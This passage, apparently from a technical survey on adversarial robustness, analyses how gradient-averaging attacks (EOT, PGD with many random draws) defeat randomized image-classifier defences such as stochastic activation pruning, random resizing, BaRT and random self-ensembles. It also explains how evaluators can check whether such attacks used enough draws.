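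The curved version is too conservative to explain much. Däubener and Fischer tested it on a Bayesian neural network (BNN) for FashionMNIST (28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing), which they smoothed with Gaussian noise so that $L$ was at most 20. Probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the condition guarantees nothing for perturbations longer than $\sqrt{1/10}\approx0.32$, even those perpendicular to the gradient. This limit is far below the length of 1.5 used in their main experiments. On 100 test images, the share that met the curved condition fell towards zero as the perturbations grew. The share that met the linear condition closely matched the measured accuracy for small perturbations, so the linear account describes the network well near the image.

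### The angle between two noisy gradients

Däubener and Fischer had no formula for the average angle. They conjectured that it grows with the gradient's variance across draws and shrinks with the length of the average gradient, and simulations with random vectors in 1,000 dimensions agreed. In high dimensions, a simple approximation is available. Let $R$ be the gradient's variance across single draws, summed over all entries, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With $S_A$ attack draws and $S_I$ inference draws, a one-step $\ell_2$ attack on the margin has

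$$\cos\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+R/S_A)(1+R/S_I)}} .$$

Each of the two gradient estimates is the average gradient plus noise that is nearly perpendicular to it and to the noise in the other estimate. The noise makes each estimate longer without making their directions more similar. In the sign example, $R$ is 100.

### Experiments with more attack draws

For FashionMNIST, Däubener and Fischer trained four small networks: a BNN, an "infinite mixture" that also draws its weights at random but learns their distribution by maximum likelihood, and two networks that add Gaussian noise to the input, with variances of 0.05 and 0.1. For CIFAR-10, they trained two wide residual networks that use dropout at prediction time, with dropout probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. They mainly used the one-step $\ell_2$ attack with 1, 5, 10, 100 and in some cases 1,000 draws. The models used 100 draws for each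 prediction.

Using more draws in the attack lowered accuracy on every model, but the effect leveled off at different numbers of draws. For the network with the weaker input noise, five or more draws lowered accuracy only slightly more than one did. For the BNN, going from 100 to 1,000 draws made little difference.

The approximation accounts for this fairly well. Däubener and Fischer's averages for gradient length and spread give an $R$ of roughly 0.8 for the network with weak input noise, 3 for the BNN and 28 for the infinite mixture. At these values, the approximation predicts that an attack using one draw achieves about 74%, 51% and 18% of the best possible average fall in the margin, respectively. With 100 draws, it predicts over 98% for the first two and 88% for the mixture. The same check is not possible for the dropout networks because their published spread is rounded to 0.0000.

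Within each pair of similar models, the one with more variable predictions kept more accuracy. Under 100-draw attacks, accuracy was 47.96% for the infinite mixture and 36.50% for the BNN. Däubener and Fischer attribute the difference to the larger angles, but noise can explain only part of it if 100 draws already achieve 88% of the possible effect. Saturated probabilities, the softmax problem from the previous section, probably contributed too, and they have nothing to do with randomness. When Däubener and Fischer attacked the averaged logits instead, the attack on the mixture became stronger, but the attack on the BNN did not.

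Däubener and Fischer also ran PGD for 100 steps, with new draws at each step. Accuracy was lower than under the one-step attack, and more draws per step lowered it further. The more variable models still did better, so they conclude that their findings do not depend on a weak attack. But since extra draws kept lowering accuracy, the attacks with fewer draws had not reached the worst case.

The experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, used an adversarially trained network with randomness added to its last layer. The perturbation budget is given as 8/225, probably a misprint for 8/255.

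| Attack draws | Accuracy under attack | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 0.203 |
| 5 | 45.0% | 0.255 |
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.268 |

The cosines rise as predicted, but they are low mostly for other reasons. They fit the approximation with an $R$ of about 0.9, which implies that unlimited draws would raise the cosine only to about 0.28. One reason is that the $\ell_\infty$ budget makes the attack step a vector of signs, which is not parallel to the gradient even on a deterministic network. The cosine there is about 0.8 if the gradient's entries are normally distributed, and lower if a few entries dominate. Cross-entropy may widen the angle further because it depends on all 100 classes, while Däubener and Fischer measure the angle for one competing class.

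The number of draws needed also varies in other work. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports no significant gain beyond ten draws per step for networks that switch between random paths. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), averaging over draws made the attack no stronger than ordinary PGD. In *DRIFT* (2025), going from 5 to 20 draws lowered the defence's accuracy by about 6 points at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 8/255. At the larger budget, going from 10 to 20 draws accounted for 6.34 of those points.

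A flat curve between one and ten draws can mean that the gradient is already reliable, or that ten draws are far too few. If the mean in the sign example were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the sign would be right 50.04% of the time with one draw and 50.13% with ten. An evaluator would see no improvement and might not try more draws. In the feature-smoothing paper, PGD was stronger than both Square Attack and transferred examples, which is other evidence that the gradients were informative.

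### The number of inference draws

Däubener and Fischer varied the number of inference draws the model averages over from 1 to 100, while keeping the attack at 100 draws. Perturbations had a length of 1.5 on FashionMNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. More inference draws might be expected to make the model easier to attack, because they bring its gradient closer to the average that the attacker estimates.

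| Model | No attack, 1 draw | No attack, 100 draws | Attack, 1 draw | Attack, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN | 83.03% | 85.21% | 35.76% | 36.50% |
| Infinite mixture | 79.15% | 85.72% | 44.67% | 47.96% |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 86.98% | 88.63% | 36.15% | 35.91% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 85.76% | 88.27% | 40.63% | 39.67% |
| Dropout 0.3 | 92.08% | 92.74% | 42.64% | 42.82% |
| Dropout 0.6 | 92.68% | 93.69% | 47.18% | 47.02% |

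For five of the six models, accuracy under attack changed by less than one percentage point. The infinite mixture gained 3.3 points, but it gained twice as much on unmodified images, where the prediction from a single draw was often wrong.

Däubener and Fischer explain the stability with an identity for the denominator of their linear condition. Because the attack draws and inference draws are independent, the expectation splits into two factors:

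$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal I,\mathcal A}\big[\|\nabla_x m_c\|_2\cos\alpha_c\big] = \mathbb E_{\mathcal I}\big[-\nabla_x m_c\big]^{\top}\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal A}\!\left[\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}\right].$$

The first factor is the average gradient, which is the same for any number of inference draws, and the second factor depends only on the attack. With fewer inference draws, the cosine is smaller but the gradient is longer, and on average these two changes cancel exactly.

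### What more attack draws cannot remove

Däubener and Fischer also claim that more attack draws can reduce the advantage of randomness but never remove it. They argue that the inference draws stay random even if the attacker takes infinitely many draws, so the cosine stays below 1. The cosine does stay below 1, but their own identity shows that it is a poor measure of the remaining protection. The table gives approximate values for $R=100$.

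| Attack draws | Cosine, 1 inference draw | Cosine, 100 inference draws | Average fall in margin, share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 95% |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.71 | 100% |

When the attacker computes the gradient from unlimited draws of the model and the model classifies with a single draw, the perturbation is almost perpendicular to the gradient of the network that classifies it. The perturbation still lowers the expected margin as much as any perturbation of that length can. If the model's prediction is the average over all draws, as Däubener and Fischer define it, the attacker has found the best linear attack and randomness offers no further protection.

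A single draw keeps some protection. In this example, an attacker who knew the draw in advance could lower its margin about ten times as much, because its gradient is about ten times as long as the average gradient. Without that knowledge, the attacker can use only the part of the gradient that the draws share. How much this helps the defender depends on how much the margin varies between draws. Suppose the attack brings the average margin to −0.5 and the margins of single draws have a standard deviation of 1. A model that uses one draw still answers correctly 31% of the time, while a model that averages 100 draws almost never does. If the average margin is 0.5 instead, the one-draw model is wrong 31% of the time and the 100-draw model almost never is.

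With more inference draws, each image's label therefore converges to the one given by the average prediction. Some images become more likely to be classified correctly and others less likely, so total accuracy can stay the same, as it did for most of the models above. The identity alone does not guarantee unchanged accuracy, because it concerns the expected margin and not the probability that the margin is positive. Using a single draw protects less if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until one draw misclassifies it.

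*Stochastic Security* (2020) avoids the ambiguity by defining its classifier as the average over draws and attacking an estimate of that average. A small average gradient then deserves more attention than high variance, because extra attack draws can average out the variance, but even a perfect one-step attack has little linear effect when the average gradient is small. A small gradient can reflect real robustness, but the classifier's average output may also be flat only near the image or because of saturation. In some Bayesian networks, the gradients may cancel out completely when averaged.

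### An attacker who knows the draw

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested how much a defence benefits when its random numbers differ from those used in the attack. The defence adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying the result. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 71.9% when the defence drew fresh random numbers after the attack and 23.7% when it reused the attack's numbers. With fresh numbers, accuracy was 59.3% when the attack averaged gradients over random draws.

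Perturbations computed with two different sets of random numbers had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. When Yuezhang and Wei computed a perturbation with one fixed set and tested it with another, the defence kept 77.4% accuracy, so the perturbation hardly transferred between sets.

They call the 23.7% the defence's genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. That goes too far for a defence that really uses fresh random numbers, because an ordinary white-box attacker cannot know them. The 48-point gap arises partly because the attacker estimates the average gradient poorly and partly because the attacker doesn't know the next draw. Averaging over more draws can improve only the estimate. It recovered 12.6 points, and nobody knows how much a better attack would add.

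Yuezhang and Wei also argue that averaging remains far from optimal, because the averaged attack's perturbation had a cosine of only 0.17 with the one computed for the known draw. But if perturbations for different draws have an average cosine of 0.08 with each other, no single perturbation can have an average cosine above $\sqrt{0.08}\approx0.29$ with all of them. The averaged attack therefore reached almost 60% of the highest cosine possible without knowing the draw. Yuezhang and Wei found no attack with a cosine between 0.2 and 1 and suggest that averaging over many more draws might produce one, but by this calculation its average cosine could not exceed about 0.29.

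## Averaging the gradient over the model's randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT) changes only the gradient used in PGD. At every step, the attacker computes the gradient for several draws of the model's randomness and moves along their average. Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok introduced the method in 2017, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, to fool classifiers with physical objects. A pattern computed for one photograph usually stops working when the camera moves, so they optimized an object's surface over random viewing angles, distances and lighting. They 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues applied the method to randomized defences, such as resizing the input at random, which poses much the same problem as a camera at an unknown distance.

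### The attack step by step

With a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ and $K$ draws per step, an $\ell_\infty$ attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Draw $K$ new values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ from the model's distribution $p(\theta)$.
3. For each value, run the whole model, including its random part, and backpropagate to the pixels.
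4. Average the $K$ gradients, take a step of size $\alpha$ along the sign of the average, and project back into the budget.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until $T$ steps are done.
6. Classify the result with new draws that played no part in the attack, preferably several times.

The method rests on an identity. If the distribution of $\theta$ does not depend on the input,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[f(x,\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x f(x,\theta)\big],$$

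so the average of the sampled gradients is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average prediction.

The attack needs $T\times K$ forward and backward passes per image. With 100 steps and 20 draws per step, that is 2,000 of each, compared with 100 for ordinary PGD. Running it with five restarts on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes 100 million of each. A graphics card can process the draws of one step together, which saves time but takes more memory. Athalye and colleagues argue that the extra computation does not make a defence more secure. In their view, a model on which an adversarial example takes ten seconds to compute is no safer than an equally robust model on which it takes one second.

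### Three ways to average

A white-box attacker can average the losses of the individual draws, or average the predictions and compute one loss from the result. Let $p_s$ be the probability that draw $s$ gives the true class. With cross-entropy, the two gradients are

$$-\frac1K\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{1}{p_s}\nabla_x p_s \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{1}{\sum_{s} p_s}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\nabla_x p_s .$$

Suppose the true class has probability 0.9 under one draw and 0.01 under another. Averaging the losses gives the gradients of these probabilities weights of 1.1 and 100, so the attack works mainly on the second draw, which it has already fooled. Pushing that draw's probability to zero lowers the mean by only 0.005, whereas doing the same to the first draw could lower it by 0.45. Taking the loss of the mean prediction instead weights the two gradients equally. Their sum is multiplied by a positive factor,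 which disappears when the attacker takes the sign, so this attack lowers the average probability of the true class.

Averaging the probabilities gives little weight to the logit gradients of draws whose probability $p_s$ is close to 0 or 1, because the gradient of $p_s$ contains the factor $p_s(1-p_s)$, which is then close to zero. Some attackers therefore average the logits and then apply the loss. The table shows how much weight each method gives to the two draws' logit gradients, leaving out factors common to both draws.

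| What the attacker averages | Draw with $p=0.9$ | Draw with $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Probabilities | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Logits | 1 | 1 |

Averaging probabilities gives more weight to a draw that is still correct, which is usually what the attacker wants. But a draw that gives the true class a probability of 0.9999 would get a weight of only 0.0001 and have almost no effect on the gradient, even if that draw decides the label. Averaging logits avoids this problem, but the result may not match the model's actual answer. Suppose a two-class model averages the probabilities from three draws with logit margins of −10, 2 and 2. The mean margin is −2, which suggests that the attack succeeded, but the mean probability of the true class is 0.59, so the label is still correct. An evaluator should therefore count successes with the model's own decision rule, whatever the attack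 optimizes.

Sitawarin and colleagues compared these objectives on their classifier with random image transformations. Averaging the losses gave the weakest attack, and cross-entropy on the mean probabilities did better. The two attacks on mean logits, one with cross-entropy and one with the margin loss, were the strongest at every number of steps and draws they tried.

The name EOT refers to more than one of these attacks. The formula from Athalye and colleagues averages the classifier's output, while the EOT baseline in the comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues averages the losses. The two are equivalent at any step that uses a single draw, but over many such steps the attack follows the average of the single-draw losses.

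### Stochastic activation pruning

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed switching off random units in a trained network without retraining it. In a layer with activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) draws $r$ units with replacement, picking unit $j$ with probability $q_j = |h_j|/\sum_i |h_i|$ on each draw. It then sets every undrawn unit to zero. Unit $j$ is kept with probability $1-(1-q_j)^r$, and SAP divides its activation by this probability if it is kept, so each activation equals its original value on average.

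With activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the largest is kept 87% of the time and scaled up to 4.6. The smallest is kept 34% of the time and scaled up to 2.9. So large activations usually change little, while small ones are mostly zero and occasionally much too large.

SAP was tested on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 89.8% of unmodified images correctly. FGSM reduced this to 66.3% when it changed each colour value by one brightness step and to 56.4% at two steps. With as many draws per layer as the layer had units, SAP raised accuracy under attack by 12.2 and 16.3 percentage points, to about 78.5% and 72.7%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 6.5 points. At 16 brightness steps, SAP did worse than the original network.

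Athalye and colleagues write that SAP's designers, Dhillon and colleagues, evaluated it with a single gradient step, and that the gradient of one draw is ineffective against a randomized network. Most of the original evidence for SAP does come from single steps, but Dhillon and colleagues derived the averaged attack themselves and, in their main tests, used FGSM with a gradient averaged over random draws. They also plotted an iterative attack with averaging, which they said took much more computation and was noisier than the same attack on the original network.

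Athalye and colleagues reduced SAP's accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, using an iterative attack that averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step. They also had to stop the gradients from exploding, which happened when an activation close to zero was divided by its survival probability, also close to zero. The result shows that SAP was not robust, but it does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the new attack also took more steps and had stable gradients.

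The averaged gradient was only approximate. SAP's survival probabilities depend on the activations and hence on the image, so the identity behind EOT does not strictly hold. Backpropagating with the surviving units held fixed omits how the pixels affect which units survive. As with BPDA's substitute derivatives, a roughly correct gradient direction was enough for the attack.

Because SAP is random, it still classified a few attacked images correctly on some runs. When Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if SAP misclassified the image in all ten runs, accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 rose above zero but stayed below 10%.

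### Random resizing and padding

Cihang Xie and others randomized the image before it reached the classifier. Their defence resizes a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random width and height of $r$ pixels, with $r$ from 299 to 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 square of zeros. Each size $r$ allows $(332-r)^2$ positions, which makes 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defence came second in an adversarial robustness competition at the 2017 NeurIPS conference.

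Its designers tried three attacks on ImageNet classifiers. One ignored the randomization, another assumed a single fixed size and position, and the strongest optimized the perturbation over a small fixed set of sizes and positions. Under the strongest attack, an Inception v3 network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The designers dismissed an attack over many more combinations as "computationally impossible" and added that it might not converge.

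Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' strongest attack had overfitted: its perturbations worked for the sizes and positions in the fixed set but failed on others. EOT avoids this by drawing new combinations at every step. It reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, and every targeted attack succeeded, even though an attack again counted as a success only if the model was wrong on all ten draws. An image that the model still labeled correctly on 10% of draws would fail that test 65% of the time. The adversarial examples must therefore have worked for nearly all sizes and positions, so not knowing the model's next draw barely hindered the attack.

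The attack can estimate the average gradient from ten random draws per step, which takes 10,000 gradients per image over 1,000 steps. The designers' objection assumes that the attack must try every combination at every step, which would take 12.5 million. Training a neural network relies on the same shortcut, since each update uses a small random batch instead of the whole dataset.

The attack also worked on defences that were both random and non-differentiable. Chuan Guo and others had proposed dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly, and rebuilding an image from small patches of clean pictures. The strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, and Guo's group called the attacker's ignorance of the random choices "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging over those choices and using BPDA for the missing derivatives.

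Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the same pattern in networks that label every pixel of an image. Transforming an adversarial image before processing it made the networks much more robust, but the gain was marginal when the attack accounted for the transformation.

### Averaging a biased gradient

More draws reduce noise, but they cannot correct an error present in every draw. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Edward Raff and others published in 2019, puts an image through a random sequence of operations such as blurring, cropping, colour changes and JPEG compression. They reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. Because several operations are not differentiable, their attack used BPDA, in which they trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and backpropagated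 through the imitation.

Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette and attacked it using 40 steps of PGD with EOT and perturbations of up to 16/255. They varied only the source of the transformations' derivatives.

| Derivatives used in the attack | Full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
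| Exact where available, otherwise imitation | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The attack worked less well with the imitation networks than when it treated the transformations as doing nothing. This was partly because each output pixel in these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so they could not learn to crop an image 224 pixels wide. The networks were also trained only on unmodified images, but during the attack they received images that earlier transformations had already changed, and errors multiplied along the sequence. Averaging the gradient over a thousand draws would only have estimated the same wrong direction more precisely. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore recommend that designers of such defences use only differentiable transformations and attack them with exact gradients.

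### When plain averaging is too weak

To test how well random transformations could defend a model, Sitawarin and colleagues built a defence from a pool of 33 differentiable transformations. They used an automated search to choose how often and how strongly to apply each one, aiming to maximize accuracy under attack. Their best attack's gain over ordinary EOT on Imagenette, described in the previous section, was much larger than its gain on CIFAR-10.

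| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with ten draws | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| PGD with averaged losses | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| Best attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

Plain averaging overstated robust accuracy by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 64 points on the dataset with larger images, so an evaluator who tested the method only on CIFAR-10 would have missed the larger failure.

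Two parts of the stronger attack address the noise directly. The first comes from research on transfer attacks. A randomized classifier resembles a very large collection of models, and the attacker samples only a few of them before the perturbed input is tested on another. Sitawarin and colleagues tried four techniques that help perturbations transfer between networks, and only one helped in every setting. It applies to residual networks, in which each block adds its output to an unchanged copy of its input. During backpropagation, the attacker halves the gradient that passes through the blocks, which gives more weight to the gradient through the unchanged copies. This makes the gradients from different random draws more similar.

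The other part is the optimizer, AggMo, which keeps several running sums of past gradient signs:

$$v_b \leftarrow \mu_b\, v_b + \mathrm{sign}(\hat g), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{\gamma}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b .$$

Here $\hat g$ is the current average over draws, $\gamma$ the step size and $B$ the number of sums. A sum with $\mu_b=0.9$ covers roughly the last ten steps, and one with $\mu_b=0.99$ roughly the last hundred. With ten draws per step, the slower sum therefore combines about a thousand draws without extra gradient computations, although the older draws come from slightly different images. Ordinary momentum uses a single sum with one value of $\mu$, but the best value changed from one setting to the next. AggMo worked well as long as $B$ was large enough.

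AutoAttack barely lowered the Imagenette model's accuracy, partly because it stops working on an image after the first misclassification. One misclassification is enough against a deterministic model, but a random model may have made the error by chance. If the model mislabels an image on 5% of draws and the attack checks it 100 times, the attack has a 99.4% chance of stopping on an image that the model still gets right 95% of the time. Counting every image that the model misclassified at least once during the attack as an error lowered accuracy only to 77.34%, so early stopping does not explain the whole failure. AutoAttack's version for randomized models, with 20 draws per step, did even worse than the standard one and left accuracy at 88.62%. Croce and Hein had used that version to lower the claimed accuracy of several randomized defences, but it is evidently not strong enough for every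 such model.

Under the best attack, the Imagenette defence had little robustness left. A deterministic network trained on PGD examples kept 37.10% accuracy at the same budget. On CIFAR-10, the random transformations provided some protection. The randomized network had 29.91% accuracy, compared with 0% for an ordinary network, but the PGD-trained network reached 45.30%.

Noise also made the randomized models harder to train robustly. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their defence on examples from 50 steps of their own attack. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 41.30%, but on Imagenette only from 6.34% to 8.68%. Fifty steps were far too few for the attack to reach full strength, so the training examples were weak. They did not try a thousand steps for every batch because it would have taken too much computation.

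### When one draw per step is enough

Ordinary PGD defeats some randomized defences. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Yue Gao, Ilia Shumailov, Kassem Fawaz and Nicolas Papernot argued that most defences that randomly transform the input contain too little randomness to stop a standard attack. Forty PGD steps with one random draw each already combine gradients from 40 draws. If single-draw gradients mostly point in similar directions, spending the same computation on more steps can be more useful than averaging.

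They also described a trade-off between robustness and invariance. A model is invariant to its randomness if every draw gives the same prediction. Designers want this on unmodified images because the random changes would otherwise cause errors, so they often train the network on randomly transformed images. But greater invariance also makes the randomness less effective against attacks. If the predictions agree everywhere around an image, so do their gradients, and the attacker learns as much from one draw as from a thousand.

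A likely example comes from the experiments on SAP, in which Dhillon and colleagues also tested networks that used dropout during both training and prediction and found no additional robustness. They suspected that the network had learned to compute nearly the same function whichever units dropout removed. Applying SAP to a network trained without it disturbed the gradient more but also reduced accuracy on unmodified images.

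Averaging can strengthen an attack on one measure while weakening it on another. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) defended a system that detects manufacturing defects in photographs. The defended system shifts the picture randomly by up to seven pixels, scores eight versions and takes the median. They compared 20-step PGD with an attack that added BPDA and averaged the gradient over ten random shifts per step, both at 8/255. The table gives the defended system's detection and localization scores on three industrial image datasets. Detection measures how well it ranks defective objects above normal ones, with 50 equal to guessing, and localization measures how well it marks the defects. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

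| Images | Detection, PGD | Detection, averaged | Localization, PGD | Localization, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 76.2 | 67.1 | 64.4 | 64.9 |
| VisA | 61.8 | 62.5 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| MPDD | 59.4 | 55.4 | 59.2 | 52.1 |

The averaged attack was stronger in three of the six comparisons and weaker in the other three. Khan and Krawczyk conclude that withstanding the adaptive attack rules out obfuscated gradients. This conclusion is too strong because the adaptive attack evidently could have been improved. An attacker who knows the defence could have run plain PGD, and so should never do worse than it.

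The same objection applies to ROSS, a detector that flags images unlike those a classifier was trained on. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, compute an existing detection score for 25 noisy copies of an image, then combine the median with a measure of how much the scores vary. Their main tests use 40-step PGD on the original score without noise. They also attacked ROSS itself on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, using EOT with five draws, but this attack was weaker than PGD on the original score. Under EOT, ROSS separated familiar from unfamiliar images about 3 points better, and when set to accept 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted about 7 percentage points fewer unfamiliar ones.

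Stoica and colleagues explain this with the finding by Gao and others, which they summarize as EOT having no advantage unless the noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.5, whereas ROSS uses 0.1. But no single noise threshold can hold for every model, because the attack depends on how much the gradient varies between draws, which also depends on the network.

The use of the median may also explain the result. The median of five scores is the score of the middle copy, so its derivative comes from that copy alone. An attack that differentiates through the median therefore runs five draws but uses the gradient of only one. Averaging the five scores during the attack and using the median only to evaluate the result would avoid this. The comparison also changed both the target of the attack and the use of averaging, so it provides little evidence about the effect of averaging alone.

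When neither attack is consistently better, an evaluator can run both and keep the more harmful perturbation for each image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend for attacks in general. With a stochastic model, the evaluator should choose between the perturbations on one set of random draws and measure accuracy on another. Otherwise a harmless perturbation can look successful by chance.

### Testing whether there were enough draws

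The simplest test is to double the number of draws until accuracy stops falling. *DRIFT* reports such a test for a defence that places one of four small filters, chosen at random for each prediction, in front of an ImageNet classifier. The designers trained the filters so that switching between them would change the direction of the classifier's gradients but not its predictions. They attacked a vision transformer using PGD with 5, 10 or 20 draws per step.

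| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At 8/255, the last doubling of the number of draws still lowered accuracy by half as much as the doubling before it. If each further doubling had half the effect of the previous one, accuracy would level off near 12%. That estimate is extrapolated from only three values, but accuracy would clearly fall below 18.47% with more draws. At 1/255, the last doubling lowered accuracy by only about one point, so 20 draws may be nearly enough.

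The main comparison with other defences relies on weaker attacks. At 4/255, the same transformer has 64.17% accuracy under PGD with BPDA and EOT, which used five draws per step, and 56.74% under EOT with the filters' own derivatives. With 20 draws, accuracy is 38.57%. BPDA weakened the attack because the filters are differentiable and need no substitute derivatives.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to attack this defence. If the choice among four filters is its only randomness, the attacker can get the exact average gradient from four passes, one through each filter. Five random draws take one more pass and include all four filters only 23% of the time. Suppose the four gradients are equally long and perpendicular to each other. The ratio of their variance to the squared length of their average, the $R$ of the previous section, is then 3. By the approximation given there, a single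 step based on five draws achieves about 79% of the largest possible fall in the margin and one based on 20 draws about 93%, while using each filter once achieves all of it.

The designers checked for gradient masking by comparing the computed gradient with small measured changes in the loss, and the two agreed closely. But they used the same random filters for both, so the agreement shows only that the derivative is correct for a given set of draws, not that the set is large enough.

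For that, an evaluator can compute two independent averages of $K$ gradients at the same image and measure the cosine between them. By the same approximation, it should be about

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{1+R/K}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R \approx K\left(\frac{1}{\cos}-1\right).$$

If two averages of ten draws have a cosine of 0.2, $R$ is about 40. A single $\ell_2$ step with ten draws then achieves 45% of the best possible effect, and reaching 95% takes about 370 draws. An attack with many steps can use fewer draws per step. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the spread of gradients by their variance, their cosine with the mean gradient and their share of matching signs, and found that the three measures rose and fell together. The spread can change as the attack moves away from the original image, so repeating the measurement at the end of the attack is worthwhile.

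An evaluator can also check the attack by measuring the loss on new draws. If the loss is high on the draws used to produce the perturbation but much lower on new ones, the attack has overfitted, as the attack on random resizing did with its fixed set of sizes and positions. Using more draws, or fresh ones at each step, should then make it stronger. If the loss is equally low on both sets, the main problem is probably not too few draws, and the evaluator should check the loss function, the step size or the derivatives.

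## Networks trained with noise inside them

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) added randomness to a network that was already trained, so any gain had to come from the randomness itself. If noise is present during training, the weights adapt to it and the network can learn a different function. Accuracy under attack can then rise because the function became smoother, because the designers also trained on adversarial examples, or because the noise weakened the attack, and a better attack removes only the last of these gains.

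### Random self-ensemble

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, added a Gaussian noise layer before every convolution. For CIFAR-10 images scaled to between 0 and 1, they used a standard deviation of 0.2 at the input of a VGG-16, a common convolutional network, and 0.1 at the inner layers. They drew new noise for every weight update. To classify an image, they ran the network several times and added up the probabilities. Accuracy on unmodified images levelled off at about ten runs, though they used 50 in their main comparisons.

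The network has to be trained with the noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise only at prediction time, accuracy fell to about 20% even without an attack. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that noise with a standard deviation of just 0.02 reduced a network's accuracy to the level of random guessing until the network was trained with noise.

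Training minimizes the average loss of single noisy runs. This also trains the ensemble of runs, because the loss of the averaged prediction is never larger than the average loss. For example, if two runs assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class, their average loss is 0.40, while the loss of the mean probability, 0.7, is 0.36.

Liu and colleagues argue that noise also makes the function smoother. For small noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss is approximately the noise-free loss plus $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the noise. They call this equivalent to limiting how fast the loss can change, but the step from curvature to slope assumes a convex loss. For two classes and a margin $m$ that is linear in the noise, the extra term is

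$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla m\|_2^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true class. A network can reduce this term by making its margin less steep, which is real smoothing. It can also multiply all its logits by a constant. Tripling them turns a margin of 4 into 12 and makes the term about 320 times smaller, although every label stays the same.

The main tests used the attack by Carlini and Wagner, which has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. It minimizes the length of the perturbation plus a constant $c$ times a margin loss, so a larger $c$ allows more distortion. Liu and colleagues adapted the attack to account for the randomness. At $c=0.03$, their VGG-16 had 86.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.93% for the undefended network. At $c=0.2$, its accuracy was 34.75%.

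It is unclear how much of this is due to the smoother function. A network with noise in training but not at prediction did worse than the full method under weak attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing ensemble, but removing the noise at prediction also gave the attacker an exact gradient, and they list "to perturb the gradient to fool gradient-based attacks" among the noise's purposes.

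*May the Noise be with you* (Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that adds noise in the first layer during training, computes its effect on the output with formulas instead of sampling, and removes it for prediction. The paper describes the resulting network's robustness as similar to that of adversarial training. Random gradients cannot explain this robustness because the network is deterministic, though a deterministic network can still have masked gradients for other reasons. The formulas are rough because they let the noise's variance pass through later layers unchanged, whereas a weight of 3 would triple its standard deviation.

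### Learned noise and what keeps it from vanishing

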